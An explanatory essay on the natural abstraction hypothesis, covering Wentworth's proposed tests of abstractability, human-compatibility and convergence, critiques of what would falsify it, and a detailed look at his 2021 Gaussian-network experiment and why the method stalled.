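# Empirical Tests of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis

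## What does the hypothesis claim, and what kinds of test does it call for?

The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that most physical systems have compact high-level summaries, that a wide variety of learners come to use nearly the same summaries, and that these are largely the concepts of ordinary human thought, such as tree, car or temperature. A learner here is any system that forms a model of its surroundings from data, whether an artificial neural network, an animal or a person. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), published a plan for testing the hypothesis in 2021.

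Much of the interest comes from alignment. People care about families and trees, not the positions of atoms, so an AI system meant to act on human wishes needs those concepts or some translation of them. Jenner, Lang and Chan argue in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) that if the hypothesis holds, AI systems would contain simple internal versions of many human concepts, and researchers inspecting those systems would have a much better chance of understanding them. If it fails, developers may have to work hard to make the systems use human concepts at all.

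### A gas and a gear

The molecules in a box of gas can be modelled as billiard balls that bounce without friction. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ of them, and a full description needs three numbers for the position of each and three for its velocity. Small errors in measuring these numbers grow with each collision. If a ball of radius R travels a distance L at an angle that is wrong by Δθ, it arrives about LΔθ off centre, and the ball it strikes leaves with an angular error of roughly (L/2R)Δθ. When the balls are ten radii apart, each collision multiplies the error by five, so ten collisions turn an error of a millionth of a degree into one of nearly ten degrees. Physicists call this growth chaos, and it soon makes the detailed measurements useless for prediction.

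Collisions don't change the gas's total energy, particle number or volume, so an early measurement of these stays accurate. These three numbers therefore contain almost all the information about the gas now that helps predict its state much later. Physicists use them, or equivalents such as pressure and temperature, in the ideal gas law. A later essay, *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, argues that where the billiard-ball model is accurate, even a superintelligence would track the energy and make the same predictions as a human physicist, since no one can realistically do better. In this example, the dynamics of the gas determine which variables are worth keeping, rather than the observer's tastes.

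A gear works similarly, without the chaos. As Wentworth explains in *Anatomy of a Gear*, the velocities of n atoms make up 3n numbers, but the atoms in one small patch of metal give almost no information about the atoms in a distant patch except through their average motion. That average gives the rotation speed, which is all that matters for the next gear. Predicting the sound of the gear when a hammer strikes it also requires the small vibrations, and no short list of numbers captures how cloth folds. A good summary answers a broad class of questions about things elsewhere, but never every question.

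"Elsewhere" also needs a definition. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview by Daniel Filan, Wentworth defines it by imagining nested shells around the system, where whatever is inside a shell affects the outside only through that shell. Moving away from the system means moving outward through the shells, which can lie in space, in time or along any chain of causes. The direction matters. If a house transmits a television show from a directional antenna, the episode is information at a distance only inside the beam. Scale also matters, as Jenner, Lang and Chan point out. A gear's rotation speed is relevant to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes it out long before it could reach another galaxy. An experimenter therefore has to pick a distance, and that choice can change the summary.

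### Bits, and variables that nobody observes

Information theory supplies the units for these measurements. The entropy of a variable X is the average number of bits, or yes/no answers, that it takes to specify its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

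I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone flips two fair coins in secret and announces only whether they match. The announcement has no mutual information with the first coin, which is still as likely to be heads as tails. But a listener who has seen the second coin can work out the first from the announcement. Noise between two parts of a physical system acts like the unseen second coin. The information is still there in principle, but no one can use it without observing everything in between.

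A latent variable, or latent, explains or summarises observed variables but is not itself observed directly. Temperature is the standard example. Measurements in two corners of a room agree because both depend on the temperature, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one corner gives you almost no further information about the molecules in the other.

With these terms the idea of a summary becomes exact. Let X be a system, Y something far away and f(X) a summary of the system. The summary is complete with respect to Y if

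I(X; Y | f(X)) = 0

which means that for someone who has f(X), the remaining details of X remove no further uncertainty about Y. In practice the quantity will be small rather than zero, and "compact" is a matter of degree. A fourth number for the gas, say one that describes a faint draught in the box, would add a little predictive power, and a hundredth number a little more. So the useful thing to plot is how much of the information at a distance a summary captures for each number it contains, and then to see whether the curve flattens early.

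### Three sub-claims, three experiments

Wentworth divided the hypothesis into abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence, and proposed an experiment for each.

Abstractability is the sub-claim that the information about a system that is relevant far away from it fits in a summary much smaller than the system. Testing this means running a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of something realistic, computing the information relevant at a distance, and checking whether a few numbers can hold it. The computation is the hard part, because a naive calculation averages over every possible state of every noisy variable in between, and even writing down the answer can be infeasible. Wentworth's example, which Jenner, Lang and Chan quote, is a wooden chair divided into patches. A table of the joint states of a hundred patches with ten states each would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth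 therefore put the search for efficient algorithms ahead of the experiments.

The telephone theorem does not make the experiment unnecessary. Wentworth proved that, in the limit of a long chain of influence, the only information that survives is information that each link passes on perfectly. He once described abstractability as basically proven on this basis. Jenner, Lang and Chan, who wrote out the formal proof, disagree, and they seem clearly right. The theorem puts no limit on how much information survives, so it would also hold in a universe where nearly all of it did. Whether only a small part survives in our universe has to be measured.

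Human-compatibility is the sub-claim that these summaries are the concepts of everyday human thought and language. Testing it involves running the same simulation, then checking whether people recognise the summaries it produces. Wentworth told Filan that he expects a match because babies learn words so quickly. A million-bit image can take 2^1,000,000 forms, and a rule that separates apples from everything else has to classify each one. A learner with no prior idea of what a concept looks like would need roughly that many labelled examples, but a baby needs only one or two.

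This shows that children start with strong expectations about which groupings should have a word, but not where those expectations come from. All babies have human brains, so Jenner, Lang and Chan treat similarity between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

Human-compatibility also doesn't require that people already have a word for every natural summary. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but Wentworth expects that they would learn it from very few examples. A fair test therefore has to distinguish concepts that people lack because they haven't seen examples from concepts that they cannot form. The scope of the sub-claim has also varied. In 2021 Wentworth equated the summaries with human concepts "exactly", but in the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* Wentworth makes the claim only for most human concepts. The weaker version is more plausible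 and harder to refute.

Convergence is the sub-claim that a wide variety of learners learn and use approximately the same summaries. To test this, an experimenter builds a simulated environment whose abstractions are known in advance, trains a learner in it, and looks for those abstractions inside the learner. Wentworth considered this sub-claim partly mathematical. He hoped for theorems stating which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments, and wanted experiments to suggest the theorems and then probe the cases they don't cover. By 2023, Jenner, Lang and Chan could find no such theorem. They also reported that it was not settled which learners the sub-claim covers. Wentworth's working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which presumably includes both evolved animals and trained neural networks.

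### Looking inside a learner

Most tests of convergence use neural networks, because an experimenter can read every number inside them. A network consists of layers of simple units connected by numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the network does its task well. Each input activates the units to different degrees, and the resulting list of activation values is the network's representation of that input.

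People can't tell by eye whether such a list encodes the speed of a gear, so researchers usually use a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity out of a representation. An experimenter might run a network on ten thousand simulated scenes with known gear speeds, record its activity, fit a simple formula that predicts speed from activity, and check the formula on scenes held back from the fitting. If the formula predicts well, the speed is present in an accessible form. Testing whether the network uses that information takes a further experiment, such as altering the activity and observing the output.

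The word "accessible" matters because mutual information ignores the effort of decoding. Jenner, Lang and Chan give the extreme example of a cryptographic function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message has the highest possible mutual information with the original, yet no one can read it. Two learners could likewise hold identical information and have nothing recognisably in common. Experimenters keep probes simple for this reason. A powerful probe might do the decoding itself, leading them to credit the network with a concept it never formed. Wentworth told Filan that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and still perform perfectly, so success at a task does not guarantee recognisable concepts inside. He expects other pressures in training, such as a preference for solutions that still work when the data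 change slightly, to favour natural abstractions.

The easiest way to obtain several learners is to train the same network more than once from different random starting weights. If two runs end with the same internal variables, the particular starting weights cannot be the reason. But the runs still share their data, design and training objective, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a wide variety of learners would agree. Tests that also change the design, the data or the type of sensory input test the hypothesis more directly.

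Wentworth's end goal was a single instrument for all of this, which he called an "abstraction thermometer". This algorithm would provably find every abstraction that a learner could acquire in any of a broad class of environments, and write them in a standard, legible form. The final test of the hypothesis would be to apply the algorithm to the real world and see whether it returns things that people recognise. But it must rest on a definition of abstraction, so if people didn't recognise its output, a critic could blame the definition as easily as the hypothesis.

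### Agreement and redundancy are separate claims

Jenner, Lang and Chan divide the hypothesis differently. Their Universality Hypothesis is that many learners acquire similar abstractions, and their Redundant Information Hypothesis is that those abstractions are functions of information that a system encodes many times over. For example, a gear's rotation speed is redundant because any small patch of the metal is enough to estimate it, whereas distant patches don't reveal the velocity of a single atom. Wentworth's later notion of a natural latent builds on the same idea. A natural latent is a variable that accounts for the dependence between the parts of a system and can still be recovered when any one part is missing.

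Evidence that learners agree need not support the claim about redundancy. Two particles on a line might always sit on the same side of the origin. If we describe them by their two positions, each position reveals which side the other particle is on, so the positions share one bit of redundant information. Physicists also describe such a system by its centre of mass and the gap between the particles. If the gap is unrelated to the side, neither of these numbers reveals anything about the other, and the redundancy is gone although nothing physical has changed. Jenner, Lang and Chan use the example to object that the definition depends on the choice of variables, but it also shows that universality and redundancy are separate hypotheses. If a hundred separately trained networks all encoded the centre of mass, that would support universality, but whether they had converged on something redundant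 would still depend on the experimenter's choice of coordinates.

Learners could also capture the same redundant information but represent it with different variables. The rotation speed and temperature of a gear are both redundant, and so is any weighted sum of them. One learner could track the speed plus twice the temperature, another the speed plus three times the temperature, and there is a continuum of other options. Full universality includes the claim that learners instead settle on a roughly discrete set of variables, with speed and temperature as separate items. The existing theorems treat the redundant information as a whole and do not address how it divides into variables.

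Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a few studies in which more powerful AI models had more similar representations than weaker ones. These results bear on universality, but they cannot by themselves confirm the mathematical description, because a similarity score between two networks does not measure redundancy in the scenes the networks processed.

The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares learners to sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because both need to move fast through water. It suggests that learners may likewise share concepts because similar pressures shaped them, whether or not the concepts are information at a distance. One reader replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, apply to practically every learner. On that view, the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement from those two pressures alone,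 and it is weakened only if agreement requires learners to have more in common. Experimenters can test this by removing shared pressures one at a time and seeing when the agreement stops.

The table matches the main kinds of test to the claims they address.

| Kind of test | Claim it addresses | What the experimenter looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation of a physical system | Abstractability | A few numbers that hold nearly all the information at a distance |
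| Algorithms that compute candidate abstractions from data | Abstractability; redundant information | A compact latent that accounts for the dependence between the parts |
| Learners trained in a world with known structure | Convergence | The built-in variables, in a form that a simple probe can read |
| Comparison of separately trained models | Convergence | The same variables in models with different starting weights, designs or data |
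| Comparison of models or computed summaries with human concepts | Human-compatibility | Categories that people recognise and already use |
| Languages invented by artificial agents | Convergence; human-compatibility | Words that divide the world where human words do |

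## What results would count against the hypothesis?

The 2024 essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two learners in the same world have different concepts, defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can nearly always blame some difference between the learners rather than accept the result as a refutation.

### Four ways to excuse a disagreement

In the essay's opening example, two learners watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through an otherwise identical black-and-white camera. They have the same goals and the same freedom to explore. An experimenter later finds a concept of blue only in the learner with the colour camera. This hardly counts against the hypothesis, since the other camera never delivered the information. Differences in surroundings don't count against it either. According to the essay, an islander's lack of a concept of laptops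 would be evidence against the hypothesis only if he moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop ten hours a day and still didn't form the concept.

Limits on memory and computing power matter too, and the essay illustrates them with a small game. The board has 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half, and the board resets to a random pattern. A program with plenty of memory can play perfectly with 72 rules, one for each colour at each of the 36 pixels. Training that penalises long programs favours a program with four rules, one for each colour in each half, which plays just as well. Only the short program needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half".

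The essay then changes only the goal. Player A keeps the scoring rule above, while player B earns points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the central 4 × 4 square. Both see the same board and must keep their programs short. The essay predicts that A will form the top/bottom concept and B the rim/centre concept. This is a thought experiment, but the prediction seems right. The two concepts have zero mutual information, because the rim makes up the same proportion of the top half (10 of 18 squares) as of the whole board (20 of 36).

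If defenders excuse all four kinds of difference, they can claim only that learners converge when they have similar sensors, surroundings, resources and goals. The essay describes this as dangerously close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the claim that learners agree if they are the same in every respect.

But the pixel game is a poor model of the world the hypothesis describes. If the starting colours are random and independent, no part of the board carries information about any other part, so a summary of one part can't help predict another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows that an exact natural latent exists only if the parts of a system are independent given some quantity that each part determines on its own. On a random board that quantity is a constant, so the theory predicts no shared concept of any region. There are about 34 billion ways to divide 36 squares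 into two groups, and a goal could reward any of them. The game therefore shows that goals can create concepts where there is no underlying structure, but it doesn't test whether goals also override structure that exists. A better version would use blocks of pixels that always change colour together, to test whether players with unrelated goals both represent the blocks.

A commenter on the essay suggested another variant, in which A and B play on the same board. Their goals conflict on 18 squares, so A gains from predicting which squares B will flip back. Because B is now part of A's environment, a sufficiently capable A should learn the rim/centre concept even though its own goal never rewards it.

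### What Wentworth would accept as a refutation

Wentworth replied in the comments and rejected most of the excuses. He said the learners do need mostly the same environment, but they don't need similar sensors. He expects that the more their sensors differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. Humans can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and still learned to speak through her other senses.

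Wentworth was firmest about differences in goals and resource limits. He wrote that failure to converge across these differences is "one of the most canonical things which would falsify NAH" (the natural abstraction hypothesis), provided that the pressures on the learners reward fairly general-purpose capabilities and the learners attain them. He argues that reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both efficient and correct. A learner that instead simulated everything in detail might need exponentially more computation or data, and one that used a bad abstraction would make worse predictions.

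In a separate exchange he used a game to explain which goals reward general capability. The players learn only late in the game how to win. Until then they do best by gathering resources, information and tools that would help under many possible rules, so they have reason to track whatever matters for many goals. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes a similar idea, the multitask hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations can serve several tasks at once than can serve one. If that is right, agreement should grow with the number of tasks, which an experimenter can vary.

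Wentworth holds that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions and that a fully general learner must be able to use nearly all of them. A narrower learner would use only a subset, which depends on its sensors and goals. Finding learners whose concepts fill a continuum would count against this view.

### Setting the capability standard in advance

Defenders of the hypothesis could use the capability condition to excuse every failure. A tarantula that sat through lectures on Bulgarian history would not acquire the human concept of Bulgaria, and *Abstractions are not Natural* expects defenders to excuse that case. But if they judge a learner too weak only because it lacks the expected concept, no result can count against the hypothesis. Before checking which concepts a learner has, experimenters have to decide how capable it must be for the hypothesis to apply.

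The standard also has to be independent of the concept under test. If every task depends on the top half of the board, every learner that passes with a short program will represent the top half, and they will agree because of the choice of tasks. An experimenter could ask learners to predict variables drawn at random from distant parts of a simulation, limit their memory and computation, set a pass mark, and examine only the learners that pass. Without the limit, a learner could pass with a huge list of special cases, like the 72 rules.

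Raising the threshold for predictive performance in steps would be more informative than using a single threshold. If the hypothesis is right, learners should disagree less as the threshold rises. If they predicted better but disagreed as much as before, that would be the failure Wentworth describes.

Prediction alone may be too narrow a standard for judging abstractions. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) analyses agents that choose among candidate abstractions by how well each one predicts a target. A coarse abstraction that merges two states with different best actions can outscore the true abstraction whatever the agent does, and the data the agent generates by acting on the coarse one never reveal the mistake. Two learners in the same environment could therefore settle on different abstractions because their designers scored them on different targets, and more experience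 of this kind would not make them converge.

Experimenters can test the subset prediction with probes. They would list the variables that improve the weaker learner's predictions on new data, then look for each one in the stronger learner. If the stronger learner predicts better but lacks many of these variables, the subset prediction fails. The variables have to help on new data because Wentworth allows that a learner may be wrong about some things, and a stronger learner need not share those errors.

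### Measuring discreteness

Concepts can differ slightly and still come from a discrete set. A critic of Wentworth's 2021 plan compared concepts to the colours chosen when reducing a picture of a dog to 100 colours. The best palette changes slightly with the measure of error, the algorithm or the angle of the dog, and the critic expected concepts to vary in the same way. Wentworth answered with a plot of points in six clusters. Different algorithms draw slightly different boundaries, and some merge the six clusters into two or three larger ones, but the groupings don't vary smoothly between six clusters and one.

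An experimenter could train many learners whose goals vary in small steps, then measure the share of inputs that each pair classifies differently for a given concept. If the learners' concepts come from a discrete set, many of these shares would be near zero and others would be large, with a gap between them, whereas a continuum of concepts would also produce values in between. The experiment needs many learners because a handful would leave gaps by chance.

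The choice of goals can also produce a false gap. If the experimenter blends the two pixel goals, with weight 1 − w on A's and w on B's, the best colour on the 18 squares where they conflict is A's until w reaches one half and B's after that. The whole target pattern therefore switches at once, because of how the score adds up and not because of any structure in the board. A safer series of goals would reward black pixels in the top row only, then in the top two rows, and so on. On a random board, the learned region should follow the goal row by row. If the top three rows always change colour together, Wentworth's view predicts that capable learners keep a concept of the three-row block even when the goal rewards only part of it.

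Some defenders would accept a weaker claim than discreteness. *Abstractions are not Natural* reports a suggestion by Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, that small changes to a goal should change a learner's concepts only slightly, and that a large change in concepts should require exponentially different goals. Testing this would require numerical measures of how similar two goals are and how similar two sets of concepts are. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* treats a concept as more natural the more strongly learning algorithms favour it, with each algorithm weighted by its efficiency. On that view, one learner without the concept would lower the concept's score but would not refute the hypothesis, so experimenters would have to fix both the weights and a minimum score beforehand.

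### Useful concepts may not be unique

A reader discussing the 2021 plan also distinguished between useful and unique abstractions. The claim that abstractions are useful means only that short summaries are good enough for prediction, and the success of science supports it. The claim that they are unique means that there is one natural set, which humans and AI systems would therefore share. Most of the promised benefit for alignment depends on uniqueness, but the reader thought that competing scientific schools counted against it.

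Traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands track a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had great difficulty with bird's-eye maps. Both this method and navigating by map work, and the people using them have the same kind of brain and senses. Wentworth could reply that capable learners can pick up any natural abstraction once they need it, but this is a weaker claim than convergence. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that humans understand the dances of honeybees only because some people spent years trying to. An experimenter should therefore record whether a learner forms a concept unprompted or only after someone teaches it.

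Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two latents over the same observed variables both satisfy mediation and redundancy, each determines the other. Redundancy means that any one of the variables is enough to recover the first latent. Mediation means that the second latent accounts for everything the variables share, so it must contain the first. The same argument works with the two latents swapped. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about one latent given the other is bounded.

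Experiments can test a theorem's assumptions, but they can't refute the theorem. The theorem here applies only when natural latents exist, which isn't always the case, and when the learners make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. If two learners predict equally well but share no latents, at least one of these conditions has failed.

### Does the observer choose the summary?

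The assumption about parts leads to an older objection, that any coarse description reflects the observer's choices. The pressure of a gas, for example, groups together a vast number of microscopic states, and someone who cared where one particular molecule was would want a different grouping. Wentworth answers that observers can't choose freely, because without extremely precise measurements they can't predict the molecule's later position any better than pressure, temperature and volume allow. When the critic pointed out that precision depends on an observer's sensors, Wentworth agreed. He relies on capable learners to build instruments that detect what their own sensors can't, as humans did with thermal cameras.

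A related objection comes from the philosophy of physics. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists must divide the possibilities into cells before they can count the states of a gas. The laws of motion don't specify these cells, but the value of the entropy depends on them. This matters little for a gas, because halving the size of every cell doubles every count, which adds the same constant to every entropy and leaves the differences unchanged. The total energy doesn't depend on the cells. The objection is stronger for systems without conserved quantities like energy.

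Wentworth also argues that physical locality limits the choice of variables, since it makes little sense to mix five distant patches of space into one. An experimenter can test this by repeating a computation with several sensor resolutions and several local ways of dividing the system. If the resulting summary changes each time, it depends on the observer.

### Outcomes for each sub-claim

Abstractability is a claim about most systems, so one exception, such as folding cloth, doesn't refute it, and experimenters need to choose their sample of systems before computing anything. To test human-compatibility, they also need to decide what counts as a match between concepts. Cultures that measured in cubits instead of metres, for example, still had the concept of distance. The sample of concepts should extend beyond physical objects, because a test confined to physics could not distinguish Wentworth's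 view from that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky, quoted in a comment on the essay, wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI system, but suspects that it might have no notion of "easy to understand".

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is a useful example of stating in advance what would count against a claim. It gives a disconfirming result for each of its five predictions about AI, and counts that result only if it comes from model families that differ in the relevant respect, because shared training data and ancestry can distort comparisons. The table applies the same caution to agreement.

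| Sub-claim | Supporting outcome | Contrary outcome | Uninformative outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | In most of a preselected sample of systems, a few numbers capture nearly all the information at a distance | In most of the sample, the captured information keeps rising steadily as the summary grows | One system summarises well or badly, or the algorithm may have missed the best summary |
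| Human-compatibility | People recognise most of the summaries, or learn the unfamiliar ones from a few examples | The summaries predict well, but people can't learn them, or most everyday concepts are missing | People lack a word for something they have never met, or use different units |
| Convergence | Learners with different sensors, goals and designs pass a preset capability test and hold the same variables | Disagreement persists or grows as the pass mark rises | Learners below the pass mark disagree, or learners with the same data and design agree |
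| Convergence on a discrete set | Concepts fall into separate tight groups, and weaker learners use subsets of them | In a world with built-in structure, concepts slide smoothly as goals change | The sample has too few learners to reveal intermediate concepts, or the scoring rule produces the jumps |

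## What did the first direct tests find, and why did they stop?

Wentworth ran the first direct test of abstractability in 2021, shortly before he published his plan. He simulated a network of 50,000 random variables and found that about three numbers contained nearly all the information in one region about a distant one. He hoped to repeat this on more realistic systems, but the method worked only for linear ones, and most of his work since then has been theoretical.

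### The simulated world

Each variable in the network is a weighted sum of a few others, called its parents, plus independent, normally distributed (Gaussian) noise. The network is a reasonable model of a solid object in a warm room, where each small chunk pulls on its neighbours while heat jostles them. It is a poor model of anything chaotic, such as a gas.

Wentworth scattered the variables over a plane and joined neighbouring points into a mesh of triangles. A mesh of 50,000 points is a couple of hundred points across, so most pairs of variables are many steps apart, as most pairs of objects are in physical space. He drew the weights at random from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. Then he picked three neighbourhoods of about 110 variables each, far from one another. He asked how many numbers computed from one neighbourhood are enough to predict another as well as all the variables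 in the first would.

### Counting the numbers in a summary

The covariance of two variables measures how strongly they rise and fall together, and for Gaussian variables, covariances capture all the dependence. Wentworth computed the covariance of every variable in one neighbourhood with every variable in another, producing a matrix of roughly 110 by 110. He then used singular value decomposition to split the matrix into separate channels. Each channel links a weighted sum of the variables in the first neighbourhood to a weighted sum in the second, and its singular value is the covariance between the two sums. The number of non-zero singular values is the number of dimensions the summary needs.

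A case with two variables on each side shows why. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are independent and each has variance 1. Far away, b₁ equals s plus noise and b₂ equals 2s plus noise, where s = 2a₁ + a₂. The covariances are:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 4 |
| a₂ | 1 | 2 |

The squares of the two singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, 4 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 25. Their product is the absolute value of the determinant, 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0. So the singular values are 5 and 0. Only one is nonzero, so a single number, s, contains all the information a₁ and a₂ give about b₁ and b₂. If b₁ depended only on a₁ and b₂ only on a₂, both singular values would be above zero and you would need two numbers.

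Real data rarely give a singular value of exactly zero. If the last entry changes from 2 to 2.01, the singular values become about 5.004 and 0.004. Someone then has to decide whether the 0.004 reflects a second channel or an error.

### Three numbers out of a hundred

These are the ten largest singular values for two pairs of neighbourhoods in the run that Wentworth published.

| Rank | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
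|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 750,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 122 | 58,800,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 251,000,000 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 2,240 |
| 5 | 0.00020 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 0.000011 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.0000053 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.0000000005 | 0.018 |
| 9 | 0.0000000003 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.0000000002 | 0.0004 |

Wentworth concluded that at most seven values in the first column and eight in the second are really above zero, and probably only three in each. Computers store these numbers to about 16 digits, but rounding in a decomposition like this often loses half of them, so he distrusts any value less than about a hundred-millionth of the largest. Exactly three values in each column are above that cutoff. If the computer had kept all 16 digits, all ten in each column would count.

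He also checked whether the summary of neighbourhood 1 was the same for neighbourhood 2 as for neighbourhood 3. The first two directions (the lists of weights that define the sums) had correlations of about 0.996 between the two cases. Two random directions in a space of about 110 dimensions would typically have a correlation of around 0.1. So the part of neighbourhood 1 that was relevant to neighbourhood 2 was largely the part that was relevant to neighbourhood 3, as the hypothesis predicts.

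Other runs gave similar results, with summaries of two to five dimensions, though Wentworth reported no statistics across runs. The main failures came when two neighbourhoods overlapped or lay very close together. The slides in Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* repeat the first five values from the left-hand column, so they don't report a second experiment.

The result could have been trivial, because everything that passes between a neighbourhood and the rest of the network has to cross its boundary. The boundary variables are therefore a complete summary for any distant region. To check for this, Wentworth fixed a centre point and enlarged the neighbourhood step by step. The number of boundary variables grew, but the size of the summary stayed flat.

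He also tried random graphs with no spatial layout, in which any two variables may be linked. In such a graph with 50,000 variables and six links each, a typical pair is only about six steps apart, so few variables are far from each other. The summaries grew to 10 or 12 dimensions, and their directions matched only some of the time. Wentworth was surprised that they worked this well. He argues that physical systems seldom have this structure, since even social networks and the chemistry of cells have local clusters.

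### How much does the result show?

Wentworth tuned the weights to the critical point between two extremes. With much smaller weights, noise wipes out all information over a distance, so the summary would need no numbers. It would need just one if the weights were much larger, because the whole network would move as a single giant component. Choosing weights between these extremes therefore doesn't seem like cherry-picking. Wentworth argued that a system that abstracts well at the critical point should do so everywhere.

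The run may not have been at the critical point, though. A mesh of triangles has about three links per point, so a variable has three parents on average. With a weight variance of 2/3, the expected variance roughly doubles from parents to child, which would explain how some covariances reached hundreds of billions. The network may have been on the side of the critical point where a few components dominate, which would make a short summary less surprising.

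The cut-off for "zero" matters more. Information that crosses a linear network gets multiplied by one set of weights after another. A channel that passes on half as much as the strongest one at each step will be about a billion times weaker after 30 steps. So the small singular values are probably nonzero but too small for the computer to resolve, and their number would depend on the distance between the neighbourhoods. That is still a kind of abstractability, but one would expect it in almost any linear system when the neighbourhoods are far enough apart.

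Another problem is that Wentworth used covariances rather than correlations. If one combination of variables in neighbourhood 1 varies a million times more than another, it will tend to dominate the covariance with every distant neighbourhood, even if the other predicts just as well. This could make the summary look shorter than it is. It could also produce much of the 0.996, because both comparisons would pick out whatever varies most within neighbourhood 1. Rescaling each neighbourhood so that all its combinations have equal variance would fix this. The singular values then become correlations, and a channel with correlation ρ carries −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, about 1.2 bits for ρ = 0.9 and less than 0.01 for ρ = 0.1. An experimenter could then plot the bits captured against the size of the summary.

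Even with that correction, this would be a test of the method more than of the hypothesis. The plan called for a detailed simulation of something realistic, but this network was random. Its variables stood for nothing, so nobody could recognise its summaries as human concepts, and the experiment involved no learner. Wentworth said he had already strongly expected it to work months before he ran it. He saw it mainly as a source of ideas for a more general theory, and in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his progress report about six months into the project, he called it a proof of concept for linear systems.

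### Why the method did not extend

In a Gaussian network, the calculation needs only matrix arithmetic. For most other systems, such as the wooden chair, it has to add up every combination of the noisy variables in between. Computer scientists class the general problem as #P-hard. The better-known class NP covers problems of deciding whether a solution exists, while #P covers problems of counting the solutions, which is usually harder. #P-hardness describes the worst case, and particular systems can be much easier, but it meant that Wentworth needed approximations from the start.

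He planned to treat a complicated system as linear within each small region, a common engineering technique that he hoped would work for at least some chaotic systems. One can measure how fast nearby trajectories separate there, and he wanted to deduce from that rate which information chaos destroys.

An example shows why it can't be done. Take a number between 0 and 1 and double it ten times. If you knew the starting number to within a thousandth, you now know a number between 0 and 1,024 to within about 1, so you can still distinguish as many cases as before. Now start again from the same number, but discard the whole-number part after each doubling, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4 rather than 1.4. Your uncertainty is again about 1, but the result always lies between 0 and 1, so you know nothing about where in that range it falls. Except at 0.5, where the second rule's result jumps from nearly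 1 to 0, the two rules are identical in every small region because both double small differences. They differ only in discarding the whole-number part, and a local approximation leaves that step out.

The trajectories of chaotic systems generally keep returning close to where they started, so what happens to the information depends on the whole loop. Wentworth wrote that he had expected an obstacle like this, but not so soon. He gave up the linear approach and turned to theory, which led to the telephone theorem. It appealed to him partly because finding conserved quantities means solving equations, which is often hard but far more tractable than adding up all the combinations. At the end of the six months he felt "very close to the first big milestone", a program that would take in a simulation and return its natural abstractions.

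### Two experiments without a write-up

The program was not completed. In *The Plan* (2022), one of his yearly reviews, Wentworth wrote that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms by the middle of that year, but that this "basically didn't happen". He mentioned two experiments he had not written up.

In one, he and Jeffery Andrade each tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours' states. The game would make a good test because its rules are completely known and people already have names for the patterns that emerge, such as the "gliders" that move across the grid. The attempts basically did not work. There is no write-up, so nobody else can tell whether the algorithm failed to find short summaries, found ones that no one recognised, or never finished running. Only the first two outcomes would bear on the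 hypothesis, and even those might be due to a flaw in the algorithm.

The other experiment looked for "local" natural abstractions in an image-generating network, and Wentworth reported that it worked quite well. He later explained that this was a small network for handwritten digits and that his standard had been low, since he had only wanted to be able to move something in the image in some natural way.

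In *The Plan*, Wentworth also noted that theory had progressed faster than he expected and practice more slowly, which can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality. He thought the gap was too small to worry about yet.

### Should theory or experiment come first?

Jenner, Lang and Chan were more worried. They pointed out in 2023 that there had been no major empirical test almost two years after the project's announcement and more than three years after work on natural abstractions began, although testing was the original reason for developing the theory. They accepted that some experiments need theory first. But researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already learning, without Wentworth's theorems, whether different networks form similar concepts.

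Wentworth replied that people who run experiments are often not measuring what they think they are. He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it in a form that would convince others. For the details he had yet to settle, he thought it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. He ran experiments when they helped him find the right definitions, and saw little value at that stage in an impressive result meant to persuade outsiders.

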